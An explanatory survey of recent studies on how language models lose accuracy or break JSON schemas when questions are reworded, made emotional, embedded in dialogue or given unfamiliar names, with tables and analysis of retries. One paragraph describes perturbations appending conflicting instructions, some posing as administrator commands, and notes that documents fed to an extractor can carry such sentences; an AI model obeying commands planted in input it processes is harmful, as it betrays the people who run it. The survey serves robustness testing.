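A cleaner test keeps the numbers and changes only the words. For *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) rewrote each of 130 high-school and competition problems four times. In one problem, two dog walkers became two book collectors and x became y, but the equation and the answer stayed the same. They chose this kind of rewrite partly because strong models had done worst on it in a small trial. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 34 models tested.

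| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5 | 97.7 | 96.9 |

GPT-5's drop equals one question in 130. The two smallest models in the table also write out long reasoning before they answer, yet they lost about ten points each, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself make it robust. These scores are averages, and Kirtane and colleagues don't report flip rates, so some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers could have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right while its score stayed stable.

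In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (August 2026) paraphrased the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic, added typing errors, inserted irrelevant sentences, padded the questions with background material and appended conflicting instructions. Each type of change had up to five levels of severity. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, weighted so that questions with more altered text count for more. The first row is ordinary accuracy on the unchanged questions.

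| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Background padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The distractions that lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by more than 20 points barely affected the two stronger models, both from 2025. Part of the improvement since 2024 may come from easier distractions, because a separate sentence on another topic is easier to ignore than a remark about small kiwis in the middle of a sum. But GPT-4o-mini had trouble with both kinds, so the newer models do seem to have improved.

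Conflicting instructions still hurt all four models. The instructions ranged from mild hints at the wrong operation to commands supposedly from an administrator. A model that obeys such a command is arguably following instructions, so this result is more about whom the model should obey than how well it reasons. But it matters to a company that runs an extractor on suppliers' documents, because a document can contain a sentence that reads like a command.

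Golsefid also made some questions unanswerable by giving them an impossible premise. Phi4-mini recognized 47 percent of these, but the other three models recognized only 7 to 8 percent and did the arithmetic on the rest, returning a number. An extractor makes a similar mistake when it invents a total for a delivery note that lists no prices.

Recent models can still lose accuracy when a task uses unfamiliar symbols. *A2RBench* (2026) measures this loss on abstract puzzles by replacing the familiar symbols with others. Accuracy fell 17.7 points for GPT-5 but only 4.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, although their overall accuracy was similar, at 39.0 and 40.9 percent.

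### Emotional wording

Users don't always write in the calm style of a textbook. In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) rewrote 900 math and science questions to express each of six emotions while keeping the quantities and relationships the same. In one original question, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, both at 18 miles per hour, ending 54 miles from home. The disgusted version describes "a disgusting 5 hours" and "nauseating trips". Qwen-2.5-3B solved the original, but for the disgusted version it answered 234, the total distance driven.

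A rewrite can change a question's length or introduce a mistake, so the researchers used two controls. They translated each emotional version back into neutral language with a program that had not seen the original, and they wrote separate unemotional paraphrases. Across 18 models, these paraphrases changed accuracy by about 1 percentage point on average, in no consistent direction. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K questions answered correctly when models were not asked to reason step by step.

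| Model | Original | Emotional | Made neutral again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.5 | 64.5 | 71.5 |
| Average of the 12 smaller models | 78.6 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
| o3 | 97.0 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 |

For the smaller models, neutral wording recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the emotional language caused it. The evidence for this is weaker for the newest models. GPT-5.4 did equally well on the emotional and neutral rewrites, so its 1.2-point drop may come from small flaws introduced by rewriting. Dokme and colleagues acknowledge that this drop is close to measurement noise.

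The emotional rewrites combine an unusual style with distracting content, and further controls help separate the two. Rewriting the questions in archaic or bureaucratic language did not lower accuracy, but adding disgusting details without emotional words lowered it by about 3.5 points. Distracting content therefore seems to matter more than unfamiliar style. The mistakes of four small models also support this. The wording drew the model away from a key quantity in 30 percent of failures on emotional questions, 14 percent on paraphrases and 4.5 percent on originals.

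The researchers propose rewording questions neutrally before a model solves them. This fixed 70 percent of the problems that models had solved in the original wording but failed in the emotional one. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because it covers only problems the models had already failed once. In the earlier example with 8 flips each way, a third wording would also correct some of the 8 lost answers by chance. Comparing results on all the questions, as the table does, avoids this problem. Telling a model to ignore emotional language worked less well. It helped two of the eight models tested, made no difference to one and made five worse.

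### The same problem inside a dialogue

Many companies use language models in chat assistants, where users pose problems in the middle of a conversation. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) tested models on eight travel tasks, such as calculating a ticket price or finding the shortest walk between several sights. They generated 100 problems for each task and presented each one both on its own and as the latest question to a travel assistant. Both versions used the same data, but the dialogue added earlier messages, instructions about the assistant's role and descriptions of tools it could call.

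Most of the eight models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. All did substantially worse in the dialogue, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the gap was generally wider for smaller models. In one example, the user wants the last train that arrives before sunset, which is listed in the prompt as 19:57. The assistant recommends a train that arrives at 9:27 pm and says this is before sunset, contradicting both the prompt and its own claim that sunset is at 9:20 pm.

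The researchers then changed one feature of the setting at a time, but no single change closed the gap. Merging the conversation into a single message improved the scores, and removing the tools often did too. Splitting an isolated problem over several messages lowered the scores, and adding the assistant's role to the isolated problems lowered them for about half of the models.

The conversation adds distraction without making the calculation harder, but it also changes how the models answer. They usually wrote out their reasoning on isolated problems but wrote much less in the dialogue, even when nobody had asked for a short reply. They often gave the answer first and justified it afterwards, when the reasoning could no longer improve the answer.

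Telling models to take more time over questions that need reasoning helped some of them, but a large gap remained. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that reasoning models could solve the problem because they work through a question separately before replying, but consider them too slow and expensive for this kind of dialogue. They did not test whether such models narrow the gap.

### Clustered points and unfamiliar rules

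Changing the data but not the wording can also cause errors. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build K-D trees, which programs use to find nearby points quickly. To build one from the points (2,3), (4,7), (5,4), (8,1) and (9,6), the model sorts them by their first coordinate and puts the middle point, (5,4), at the top. It then splits the two points on each side by their second coordinate. With larger sets, it keeps splitting, alternating between the coordinates.

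He and colleagues tested models on points spread evenly over the plane and on points arranged in circles, crescents or clusters. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell sharply on the uneven arrangements, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell less. The procedure and the number of points are the same, so they regard the difficulty as constant and attribute GPT-4.1's drop to reliance on memorized patterns. That is plausible, but clustered points lie closer together, and language models may be worse at comparing numbers that differ only in their later digits. The experiment would isolate the effect of the shift better if the coordinates were as far apart in the uneven sets as in the even ones.

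Newer models are better at the task itself. On the benchmark's main K-D tree problems, o4-mini scored 0.47 out of 1 and GPT-5 scored 0.85. The researchers did not test GPT-5 on the uneven arrangements.

In another of their experiments, o4-mini worked with a K-D heap, which keeps points in order of priority and needs a rule for breaking ties. The usual rule compares the coordinates one by one. When the prompt told the model to compare the points' distances from the origin instead, its score fell by more than 0.40. The new rule needs a little more arithmetic, but the researchers found that the model often kept using the old one. An extractor that keeps using the English decimal point on the German credit note, despite its instructions, fails in the same way.

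Turning a formal problem into a story also lowered scores. In one version, a queue became a line of children at an ice cream truck, and models sometimes failed to treat "another child was served" as removing the first child from the line. The story changes the wording but also makes the task harder, because the model has to infer which operation each sentence describes. All these tasks required answers that followed a JSON schema. A check of 1,620 trials found no schema violations, so every wrong answer in those trials was correctly formatted.

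### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

The studies so far mostly grade the final answer, so they miss cases where a model is right for the wrong reason. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, looked for such cases in reports on software vulnerabilities. They gave ten models 114 pieces of code with a known security flaw, along with the repaired version of each. The models had to return a verdict and a `root_cause` field explaining it. GPT-5 compared each explanation with the known cause, and its judgments matched human experts' about 95 percent of the time.

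Of the 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3 percent) had wrong reasoning behind them. In one report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function as vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the faulty one as "good practice". A programmer who followed this advice would leave the flaw in place.

Luck explains part of this result. Half of the samples were vulnerable and half were repaired, so guessing at random would give the right verdict 50 percent of the time, and the models were right only 52.5 percent of the time. Many of their correct verdicts could therefore be guesses, which would help account for the wrong explanations that accompany many of them. The share of correct verdicts with wrong explanations might be lower on a task the models can do well, such as reading an ordinary invoice.

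To test whether correct reasoning survives surface edits, the researchers edited 100 short test programs without changing what they did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They left the lines that caused the flaw alone and checked that the edited programs still compiled. The edits shift the input distribution and add distractions, and the extra code may also make the programs harder to follow.

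Lu and colleagues measured the result with a reasoning F1 score, which combines two quantities. Recall R is the share of vulnerable programs for which both the verdict and the reason are right. Precision P falls when a model raises false alarms. The score is 2PR / (P + R). It fell by 26.7 points on average when the models received only the code, and by 14.5 points when the prompt also named the type of flaw to look for. Averaging the published scores by type of model gives these percentages:

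| Models and prompt | Original code | Edited code |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard models, code only | 38.7 | 15.2 |
| Four reasoning models, code only | 75.6 | 44.1 |
| Six standard models, type of flaw named | 42.7 | 31.1 |
| Four reasoning models, type of flaw named | 91.0 | 72.2 |

The reasoning models scored higher on both the original and the edited code. The edits lowered their scores by more points, but by a smaller proportion. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 fell from about 69 to about 23 percent when they received only the code, so a high score on the original programs did not guarantee a high score after surface changes. The published recall figures imply about 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the edited one, a difference far too small to explain the drop.

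The repaired programs allow the opposite test, in which a small change to the code should change the answer and a model can fail by ignoring it. Each model reasoned correctly about both the flawed and the repaired version in fewer than 30 percent of pairs. The invoice company could run both kinds of test on its extractor. Rewording a credit note should not change the label, but turning it into an invoice should change the label from `refund` to `payment` and the explanation to match.

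## Experiments on pretrained models: output format when the input changes

A model can also still answer correctly after an input changes but stop following the required format. Some researchers study this by changing an input and counting how many outputs break the format.

Over a month of mail, the extractor's rate of schema deviations is

P(deviation) = Σ P(k) × P(deviation | k),

where the sum runs over every kind of input k. If 2 percent of documents are German credit notes and 30 percent of those break the schema, they add 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. An experiment measures P(deviation | k) for a kind of input that the researchers chose. It doesn't measure P(k), how often that kind arrives, so the same failure rate may matter a lot to one company and hardly at all to another. Only records from actual use can supply P(k).

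### Early work on small changes to the prompt

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2025) reports that Sclar and colleagues showed in 2024 that accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning. Adding spaces, changing punctuation or reordering the answer options was enough to change the output. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues found that minor formatting changes led GPT-4o to give different answers. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words lowered accuracy more than rearranging sentences did.

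These experiments measured accuracy, but some of the lost accuracy may come from correct answers in the wrong format. A grading program that accepts only the single letter "B" marks "The best option here is B" as wrong, even when B is correct.

### Rewording the request

In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested whether rewording a request changes the format of a model's answer. They took 150 requests from four types of task and wrote five variants of each by changing words, changing the sentence structure or expanding the text. They gave all 900 prompts, including the originals, to five small models from 2025. Some requests asked for only a label or a single choice, but the models often answered the reworded versions in conversational prose.

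Only about 22 percent of the replies to these reworded prompts contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng report that the rest fell outside the allowed answers entirely. The type of task predicted the problem better than the choice of model did. The problem appeared even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain it.

The two percentages add up to 100, so there is no separate share for replies that gave a wrong label in the right format. Small models surely choose a wrong label sometimes, so the 78 percent probably includes some of these ordinary mistakes. How serious the rest are depends on whether the rewording kept the format instruction. A prose reply is a failure to follow instructions if the variant still says "answer with one word", but it is reasonable if the variant drops that phrase, although it still breaks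 the program that reads it.

### Rewording the instructions for a JSON object

Maiti and Chowdhury tested a format closer to the extractor's in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, presented at a workshop in April 2026. They asked eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. Each answer had to be a JSON object with a label, a supporting passage of 5 to 10 words copied from the text, and a list of three short phrases, also copied. They ran an original prompt and three rewordings of it three times each. The table shows the percentage of outputs from which a program could extract a JSON object.

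| Model | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 97.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

With the original prompt, Qwen2.5-7B produced a readable object in all three runs for 98.4 percent of the news items. It lost the format with two of the rewordings, and chance variation between runs was far too small to explain the drop. It still gave the same label as before for about 95 percent of the items. The other three models kept the format for more than 95 percent of the items with every prompt.

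Qwen may have failed for a simpler reason, which is that two of the reworded prompts left out the requirement that `trigger_terms` be a list. The original prompt and rewording 2 state this requirement. Rewordings 1 and 3, the two that Qwen failed on, state only that `trigger_terms` must "contain" three phrases, although Maiti and Chowdhury describe all the prompts as giving identical requirements. In one failure, Qwen wrote `"trigger_terms": "Ryder Cup", "US", "golf"`, without the square brackets that make a JSON list. This doesn't explain the results for Llama-3-8B, which failed with rewording 2 and did well with rewording 3.

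Olmo-3-7B's low score can also be read as a consistent failure, although the paper describes the model as unstable even when the prompt stays the same. With the original prompt, it produced readable JSON for 38.2 percent of items on average and for 34.7 percent in all three runs, so it succeeded on mostly the same items each time. It may have failed on the others because it reached the 150-token limit before finishing the JSON object.

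A strict parser would have rejected most of the outputs in the table, even those from the stable models. No combination of model and prompt produced the JSON object alone in more than 15.4 percent of outputs. The share that also met the rules on copying and length never exceeded 58 percent.

When a company uses the same instructions for thousands of documents, the wording changes only when someone edits it, but each edit affects every document. Three rewordings are too few to estimate how many edits would cause a breakdown. They show that a developer who changes "must be a number" to "must contain the amount" should rerun the tests.

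### Adding examples to the prompt

Worked examples, which are meant to clarify the format, can make very small models break it. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports tests of models that read both images and text, using gradually increasing numbers of labeled example images. In LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, accuracy eventually crashed and 90 to 98 percent of the outputs were malformed. Qwen2-VL-2B lost half its accuracy but never produced a malformed label, so a format validator would have accepted all its mistakes.

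The examples came from the same task and used the same labels as the test images, so unfamiliar content can't explain why the two models lost the format. Both models have about half a billion parameters, and larger models may well keep the format with far more examples.

### Harder problems

Harder problems can cause errors in a model's reasoning, its output format or both. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects with puzzles about the order of events. In a simple puzzle, A comes after C, B takes place during C, and the model must say whether A comes after B. It has to return a JSON object with a list of reasoning steps and a final yes or no. A program checks each step against everything that follows from the stated facts.

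The researchers set the difficulty of a puzzle with the formula

D = n^1.75 × w,

where n is the number of events and w is the average weight of the stated relations. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for relations such as "overlaps", which involve several conditions at once. Three events give a difficulty of about 10, and sixteen events give about 185. The benchmark has 200 questions at each of six levels. The table shows percentages at the highest level. The last two models are smaller ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

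| Model | Answer and all steps right | Answer right, but a step wrong | Answer wrong or unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 | 22.0 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 72.5 | 15.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.5 | 2.0 | 37.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 29.5 | 23.5 | 47.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.5 | 24.5 | 60.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5-mini returned a readable object for all 1,200 questions. Harder questions made their reasoning worse but didn't break the format. The share of Claude's answers that were right despite a wrong step rose from 3.5 percent at the lowest difficulty level to 22 percent at the highest. Zhou and colleagues call such answers "spurious guessing", but Claude got 97.5 percent of the yes-or-no answers right at the highest level, far more than it would have by guessing. Many of its wrong steps were probably slips that didn't affect the conclusion.

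DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. At the highest level, 74 of its 200 outputs ended before the object was complete, compared with at most 18 at any other level. Of the 126 it finished, 121 (96 percent) were right in every step. The unfinished puzzles may have been harder, so this figure could overstate the model's accuracy. Still, nearly all of its failures at this level were outputs that ran out of space. The researchers attribute these to the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, but they had also capped every output at 8,192 tokens, and a higher cap would presumably have let some of them finish.

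Smaller models often repeated the same step until they reached the limit. Zhou and colleagues inspected 20 unreadable outputs from each of the six models that produced any. Only six of these 120 outputs were unreadable because the model failed to follow the JSON format, and all six came from the two smallest models. The rest were loops or chains of reasoning that grew too long.

The researchers' parser tolerated small irregularities, so it accepted some objects that did not follow the instructions. GPT-5-mini once wrote the relation `less_than`, which is not one of the 13 the prompt allows. Zhou and colleagues count this as a logical failure, but a schema listing the permitted relations would have rejected it as a schema deviation. The number of format failures therefore depends partly on how much the schema specifies.

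### Unfamiliar names and values

Models also invent values when a format is new to them. *Pramana* (Sathish, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 55 examples of a six-part format from Navya-Nyaya, an Indian school of logic. The first part must classify the doubt behind the question as one of five types. Six of ten test outputs broke the format, two of them by inventing a type. One invented type was "vipratipatti_samshaya", which joins a real type of doubt to the name of the section. Ten outputs are too few to estimate how often this happens. It is also unclear whether the model still reasoned correctly when it broke the format, because one table reports ten correct answers and another implies four.

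Larger tests have used tools, which are programs that a model can call by writing a name and parameters. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions and must copy the right name exactly. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested small models on RoTBench, a benchmark of 568 tools that also has versions with altered tool names. The descriptions stay the same, so a model can still work out what each tool does. The table shows how often three of the models chose the right tool, in percent.

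| Tool names | Llama3.1-8B | Llama3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 56.2 | 49.5 |
| Misspelled | 37.1 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| Reversed or random letters | 31.9 | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Swapped between tools | 48.6 | 47.6 | 47.6 |

Swapping the names did less damage than misspelling them, although a swapped name is misleading and a misspelled one is still recognizable. This may be because models tend to correct a misspelling as they write, and so name a tool that doesn't exist, whereas a swapped name is an ordinary one they can copy easily. If so, the models often identified the right tool but failed to reproduce its unusual name. An extractor might similarly return `amount_gross` when the schema requires `amt_gross_2`.

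### Renaming the schema to suit the model

Lee and colleagues propose a method called PA-Tool, which replaces the names in a schema with names the model already favors. They give the model a description of a tool or parameter and ask it for a name 32 times, with some randomness. They then score each suggestion sᵢ by counting how many of the others resemble it:

φ(sᵢ) = number of other suggestions sⱼ with d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × L.

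Here d is the edit distance, counted in single-character changes, and L is the length of the longest suggestion. If the longest has 15 characters, names up to three changes apart count as similar. `total_amount` and `total_amt` would be similar, because deleting three letters turns the first into the second. The suggestion with the highest score becomes the new name, and ties go to the model's suggestion at temperature zero. Ordinary software can translate the new names back, so the company's database could keep `amt_gross_2` while the model is given `total_amount`.

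Renaming raised Llama3.1-8B's score on RoTBench from 58.1 to 68.6 percent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 49.5 to 55.2. The benchmark has only 105 cases, so Qwen's gain amounts to six cases and could be due to chance. On MetaTool, a benchmark with 4,287 cases, renaming cut Llama3.1-8B's errors with invented tool names by 80 percent. The effect was weaker in simulated customer service conversations, where such errors fell from 115 to 98.

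The researchers believe the method works because it finds names that were common in the model's training data. As a test, they trained models further on a set of tool schemas, and the models' suggestions for those tools became more alike. But the new names may help simply because they are clearer. For example, "Figlet" became `ascii_converter`. Human raters preferred the new names in just over half of comparisons and the originals in about a tenth. Names generated by one model usually helped other models too, which fits either explanation. The scoring formula may not matter much, since PA-Tool and picking the most frequent suggestion each did better in 8 of the 16 MetaTool comparisons.

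### Renaming and constrained decoding

Constrained decoding can prevent invented names by blocking every token that would lead to one. Lee and colleagues compared it with renaming and tried the two together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RoTBench tool selection and on MetaTool's reliability test, in which no tool fits the request and the model should answer "None".

| Test and model | Original | Renamed | Constrained | Both |
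|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoTBench, Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 | 18.1 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| RoTBench, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 55.2 | 78.1 | 76.2 |
| RoTBench, Llama3.2-3B | 56.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 68.6 |
| RoTBench, Llama3.1-8B | 58.1 | 68.6 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
| Reliability, Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 86.2 | 60.9 | 74.5 |
| Reliability, Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 88.2 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
| Reliability, Llama3.2-3B | 43.6 | 60.6 | 72.3 | 65.5 |
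| Reliability, Llama3.1-8B | 53.5 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.3 |

On RoTBench, constrained decoding raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 30 cases out of 105, far more than renaming did. In most of those cases, the model could evidently pick the right tool but didn't write its choice in a usable form.

On the reliability test, constrained decoding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 83.6 to 60.9 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that a list of permitted names makes a model more likely to choose a tool even when none fits. However, the list included "None", and the same constraint raised both Llama models' scores, so any such effect depends on the model. When Qwen2.5-3B chooses an unsuitable tool, the output still satisfies the schema, so the receiving program will run the tool.

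Renaming usually helps larger models less, because they invent fewer names. Llama3.3-70B fell by one case on RoTBench, from 75.2 to 74.3 percent. GPT-4.1-mini gained four cases there, but its score rose from 72.2 to 84.3 percent on MetaTool requests that needed several tools at once. All the schemas were in English, so these results don't show how well the method would choose field names for a German supplier's documents.

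## Logged calls: how outputs break a schema and what retries repair

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) ran a whole pipeline with nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic, saved every answer and sorted the failures afterwards. The logs contain 3,997 attempts from August 2026, of which 1,126 failed. They show which schema deviations arise when nobody changes an input to cause them, and what happens when a program sends the error back and asks again.

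### A three-step pipeline

Each run answers one question in three steps. The `identify` step lists the people, places or other entities in the question and gives each an identifier. The `gather` step collects facts about them, and the `answer` step writes a reply with a confidence score.

Each step has its own schema, written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. An identifier must have 3 to 31 characters, begin with a lower-case letter and contain only lower-case letters, digits and underscores. The final answer may have up to 400 characters, and a note on how well the facts cover the question may have up to 250. The prompt includes the schema and asks for only the JSON, without markdown fences, but nothing enforces this during generation.

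If an output fails validation, the pipeline adds it to the conversation, followed by the validator's error message, and asks for a new answer. It retries up to three times, so each step gets up to four attempts. If all four fail, the run ends, because the later steps need the missing data.

### Seven kinds of failure

Verma wrote a program that assigns each failed attempt to one category. The table's examples of an introduction and an unlisted value are invented.

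| Failure | Example | Count | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | An object between two lines of backticks | 681 | 60.5 |
| Wrong length | An answer of 417 characters, with a limit of 400 | 263 | 23.4 |
| Pattern violation | The identifier `888_7th_avenue` | 126 | 11.2 |
| Schema in place of data | An object with the fields `properties` and `required` | 38 | 3.4 |
| Introduction before the object | "Here is the object you asked for:" | 9 | 0.8 |
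| Value not on the permitted list | An entity type of "building" | 8 | 0.7 |
| Unreadable JSON | An empty answer after 4,096 tokens | 1 | 0.1 |

A GPT-5.6 model had to name an entity after its street address and returned `888_7th_avenue`. The identifier matches the address but failed because it starts with a digit. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the prompt has no instructions for converting names that start with a digit.

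A model sometimes returns the schema itself, with the fields described but not filled in. The invoice extractor, for example, would return an object that defines `total` as a number but doesn't contain the invoice's total. GPT-4o did this in 29 of its 70 first attempts at the `answer` step and never in the other two steps. It returned a valid object on the first retry every time.

Verma checked the program by labeling 100 failures by hand without seeing its categories, and agreed with it on 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, the validator had found a text that was too long, which Verma could not confirm by eye. The program had not misapplied its rules in any of the 31.

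### Similar failure rates, different failures

The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed for each model, and the most common failure as a percentage of that model's failures.

| Model | Failure rate | Most common failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1 | Fence | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4 | Fence | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | Schema in place of data | 72.5 |
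| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7 | Length | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6 | Pattern | 66.7 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 5.3 | Pattern | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | Length | 76.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 4.1 | Pattern | 72.7 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 3.5 | Pattern | 88.9 |

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini fail about equally often, but each has a different problem, so a developer can't tell what to fix from the failure rate alone.

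Of all attempts, 28.2 percent failed, but Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Excluding Haiku 4.5, the failure rate was 9.3 percent. The shares for the four models at the bottom of the table are rough because each is based on 9 to 14 failures.

A newer model can also bring back an old problem. Sonnet 4.6 never added a fence in 502 attempts, but Sonnet 5 added one in 41 of 313.

### From general knowledge to finance

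Six of the models answered questions from two collections. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and FinanceBench questions concern companies' financial reports. The domain changed between the collections, while the schemas and instructions stayed the same.

Sonnet 5 failed about equally often on both, in 21.6 percent of attempts on HotpotQA and 21.1 percent on FinanceBench. But fences made up 81.4 percent of its failures on HotpotQA and only 25.0 percent on FinanceBench. Counting failures per attempt shows what changed:

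| Sonnet 5, percentage of attempts | HotpotQA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 17.6 | 5.3 |
| Any other failure | 4.0 | 15.8 |
| All failures | 21.6 | 21.1 |

Fences were rarer on FinanceBench than on HotpotQA, but length and pattern violations were more common, so the total failure rate was about the same. A company that tested on HotpotQA might decide that fences were the main problem and write a program to remove them. By Verma's counts, 5.5 percent of attempts would still fail on HotpotQA and 16.7 percent on FinanceBench.

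The other five models all failed more often on the financial questions. Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 64.9 to 70.7 percent. Opus 4.8 and the three GPT-5.6 models together failed 15 of 660 attempts on HotpotQA (2.3 percent) and 32 of 392 on FinanceBench (8.2 percent). The change of domain seems to have made schema deviations more common, even in the strongest models.

Ten of Opus 4.8's eleven failures on FinanceBench were length violations, which may have happened because financial answers need more words rather than because the content was unfamiliar. The comparison is also small, covering the first 50 questions of one collection and at most the first 30 of the other.

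### What a fence can hide

Suppose the invoice extractor returns a JSON object inside a Markdown code fence, with an explanation of 230 characters where the schema allows 200. The parser fails at the first backtick, so the validator never checks the explanation's length, and the retry message reports only invalid JSON. The model removes the fence but leaves the explanation unchanged, so the second attempt also fails. The new error message includes the 200-character limit, but the model has already used two of its four attempts.

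To find out how often this happens, Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced outputs and validated what was left. Of these, 327 (48.0 percent) passed. Among the 354 that failed, 327 had a length violation, 26 had a pattern violation and one lacked a required field. Including these hidden cases, the logs contain 590 length violations, more than twice the 263 in the table of categories.

Two models used fences. Removing the fence was enough to fix 37 of Sonnet 5's 41 fenced outputs but only 290 of Haiku 4.5's 640. The pipeline reported only invalid JSON in 354 of its 1,101 retry messages, although the object inside the fence also broke the schema.

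Parser errors can mislead in other ways. *templar* (2026) describes 409 logged outputs from models that wrote templates for radiology reports. After the researchers' program had removed fences and reasoning text, 28.1 percent still failed to parse, mostly because the output ended too early. Sometimes a model broke off an object in the middle of a string and started again, which the parser reported as an invalid control character. Outputs in that project could exceed 13,000 tokens. Verma's were much shorter, which probably explains why only one seems to have been cut off for length.

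### What retries repaired

Retries succeeded after 679 of the 704 failed first attempts (96.4 percent), so 948 of 973 runs finished all three steps. Haiku 4.5 finished 142 of its 166 runs but needed about nine attempts per finished run, when the minimum is three.

All 475 of Haiku 4.5's first attempts had a fence, although the prompt prohibited fences. We can follow these 475 steps through the retries using the published counts. The last column counts outputs that broke some other rule, with or without a fence.

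| Attempt | Outputs | Passed | Had a fence | Broke another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 475 | 214 |
| 2 | 475 | 240 | 165 | 206 |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 0 | 144 |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 0 | 24 |

After the first error message, which was always about invalid JSON, the number of code fences fell by almost two thirds, but the number of outputs that broke another rule hardly changed. The error messages before the fourth attempt all mentioned a length limit, and 120 of the 144 outputs from that attempt passed. This suggests that Haiku 4.5 mostly fixed the fault described in the error message and left the others unfixed.

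All 24 steps that used up their four attempts ended on a length violation, and in each step the same field was too long every time. In 23 of them, only one error message before the last attempt reported the length error. Verma therefore recommends removing the fence before validation, so that the first retry message can report the length error. The study did not test this, and a specific message doesn't always help. In GPT-4o-mini's one incomplete run, the model kept breaking an identifier rule even though each error message stated the required pattern.

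A more tolerant parser may prevent many of these failures. In *STEMGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models operate a simulated electron microscope, the software extracts the JSON object from any code fence around it. Haiku 4.5 never ran out of retries in 150 episodes, though the task and schema were different. GPT-5 mini did run out, because its output limit of 1,024 tokens was too small for the object and every retry hit the same limit.

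### Longer limits and firmer prompts

A length violation can mean that the limit is too tight. Sonnet 4.6 had 18 length violations in 178 attempts. Eight were notes of 251 to 315 characters, with a limit of 250, and nine were answers of 417 to 500 characters, with a limit of 400. Verma raised the limit for notes to 1,000 characters, for answers to 1,200, and for a single fact from 400 to 800, then revalidated the same stored outputs. All 18 passed, and the failure rate fell from 15.7 to 5.6 percent. A fresh run with the new limits had a failure rate of 7.4 percent and no length violations.

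This is a good reason to measure how long outputs usually are before setting a limit. But if a database column holds only 250 characters, raising the schema's limit just moves the failure to the database.

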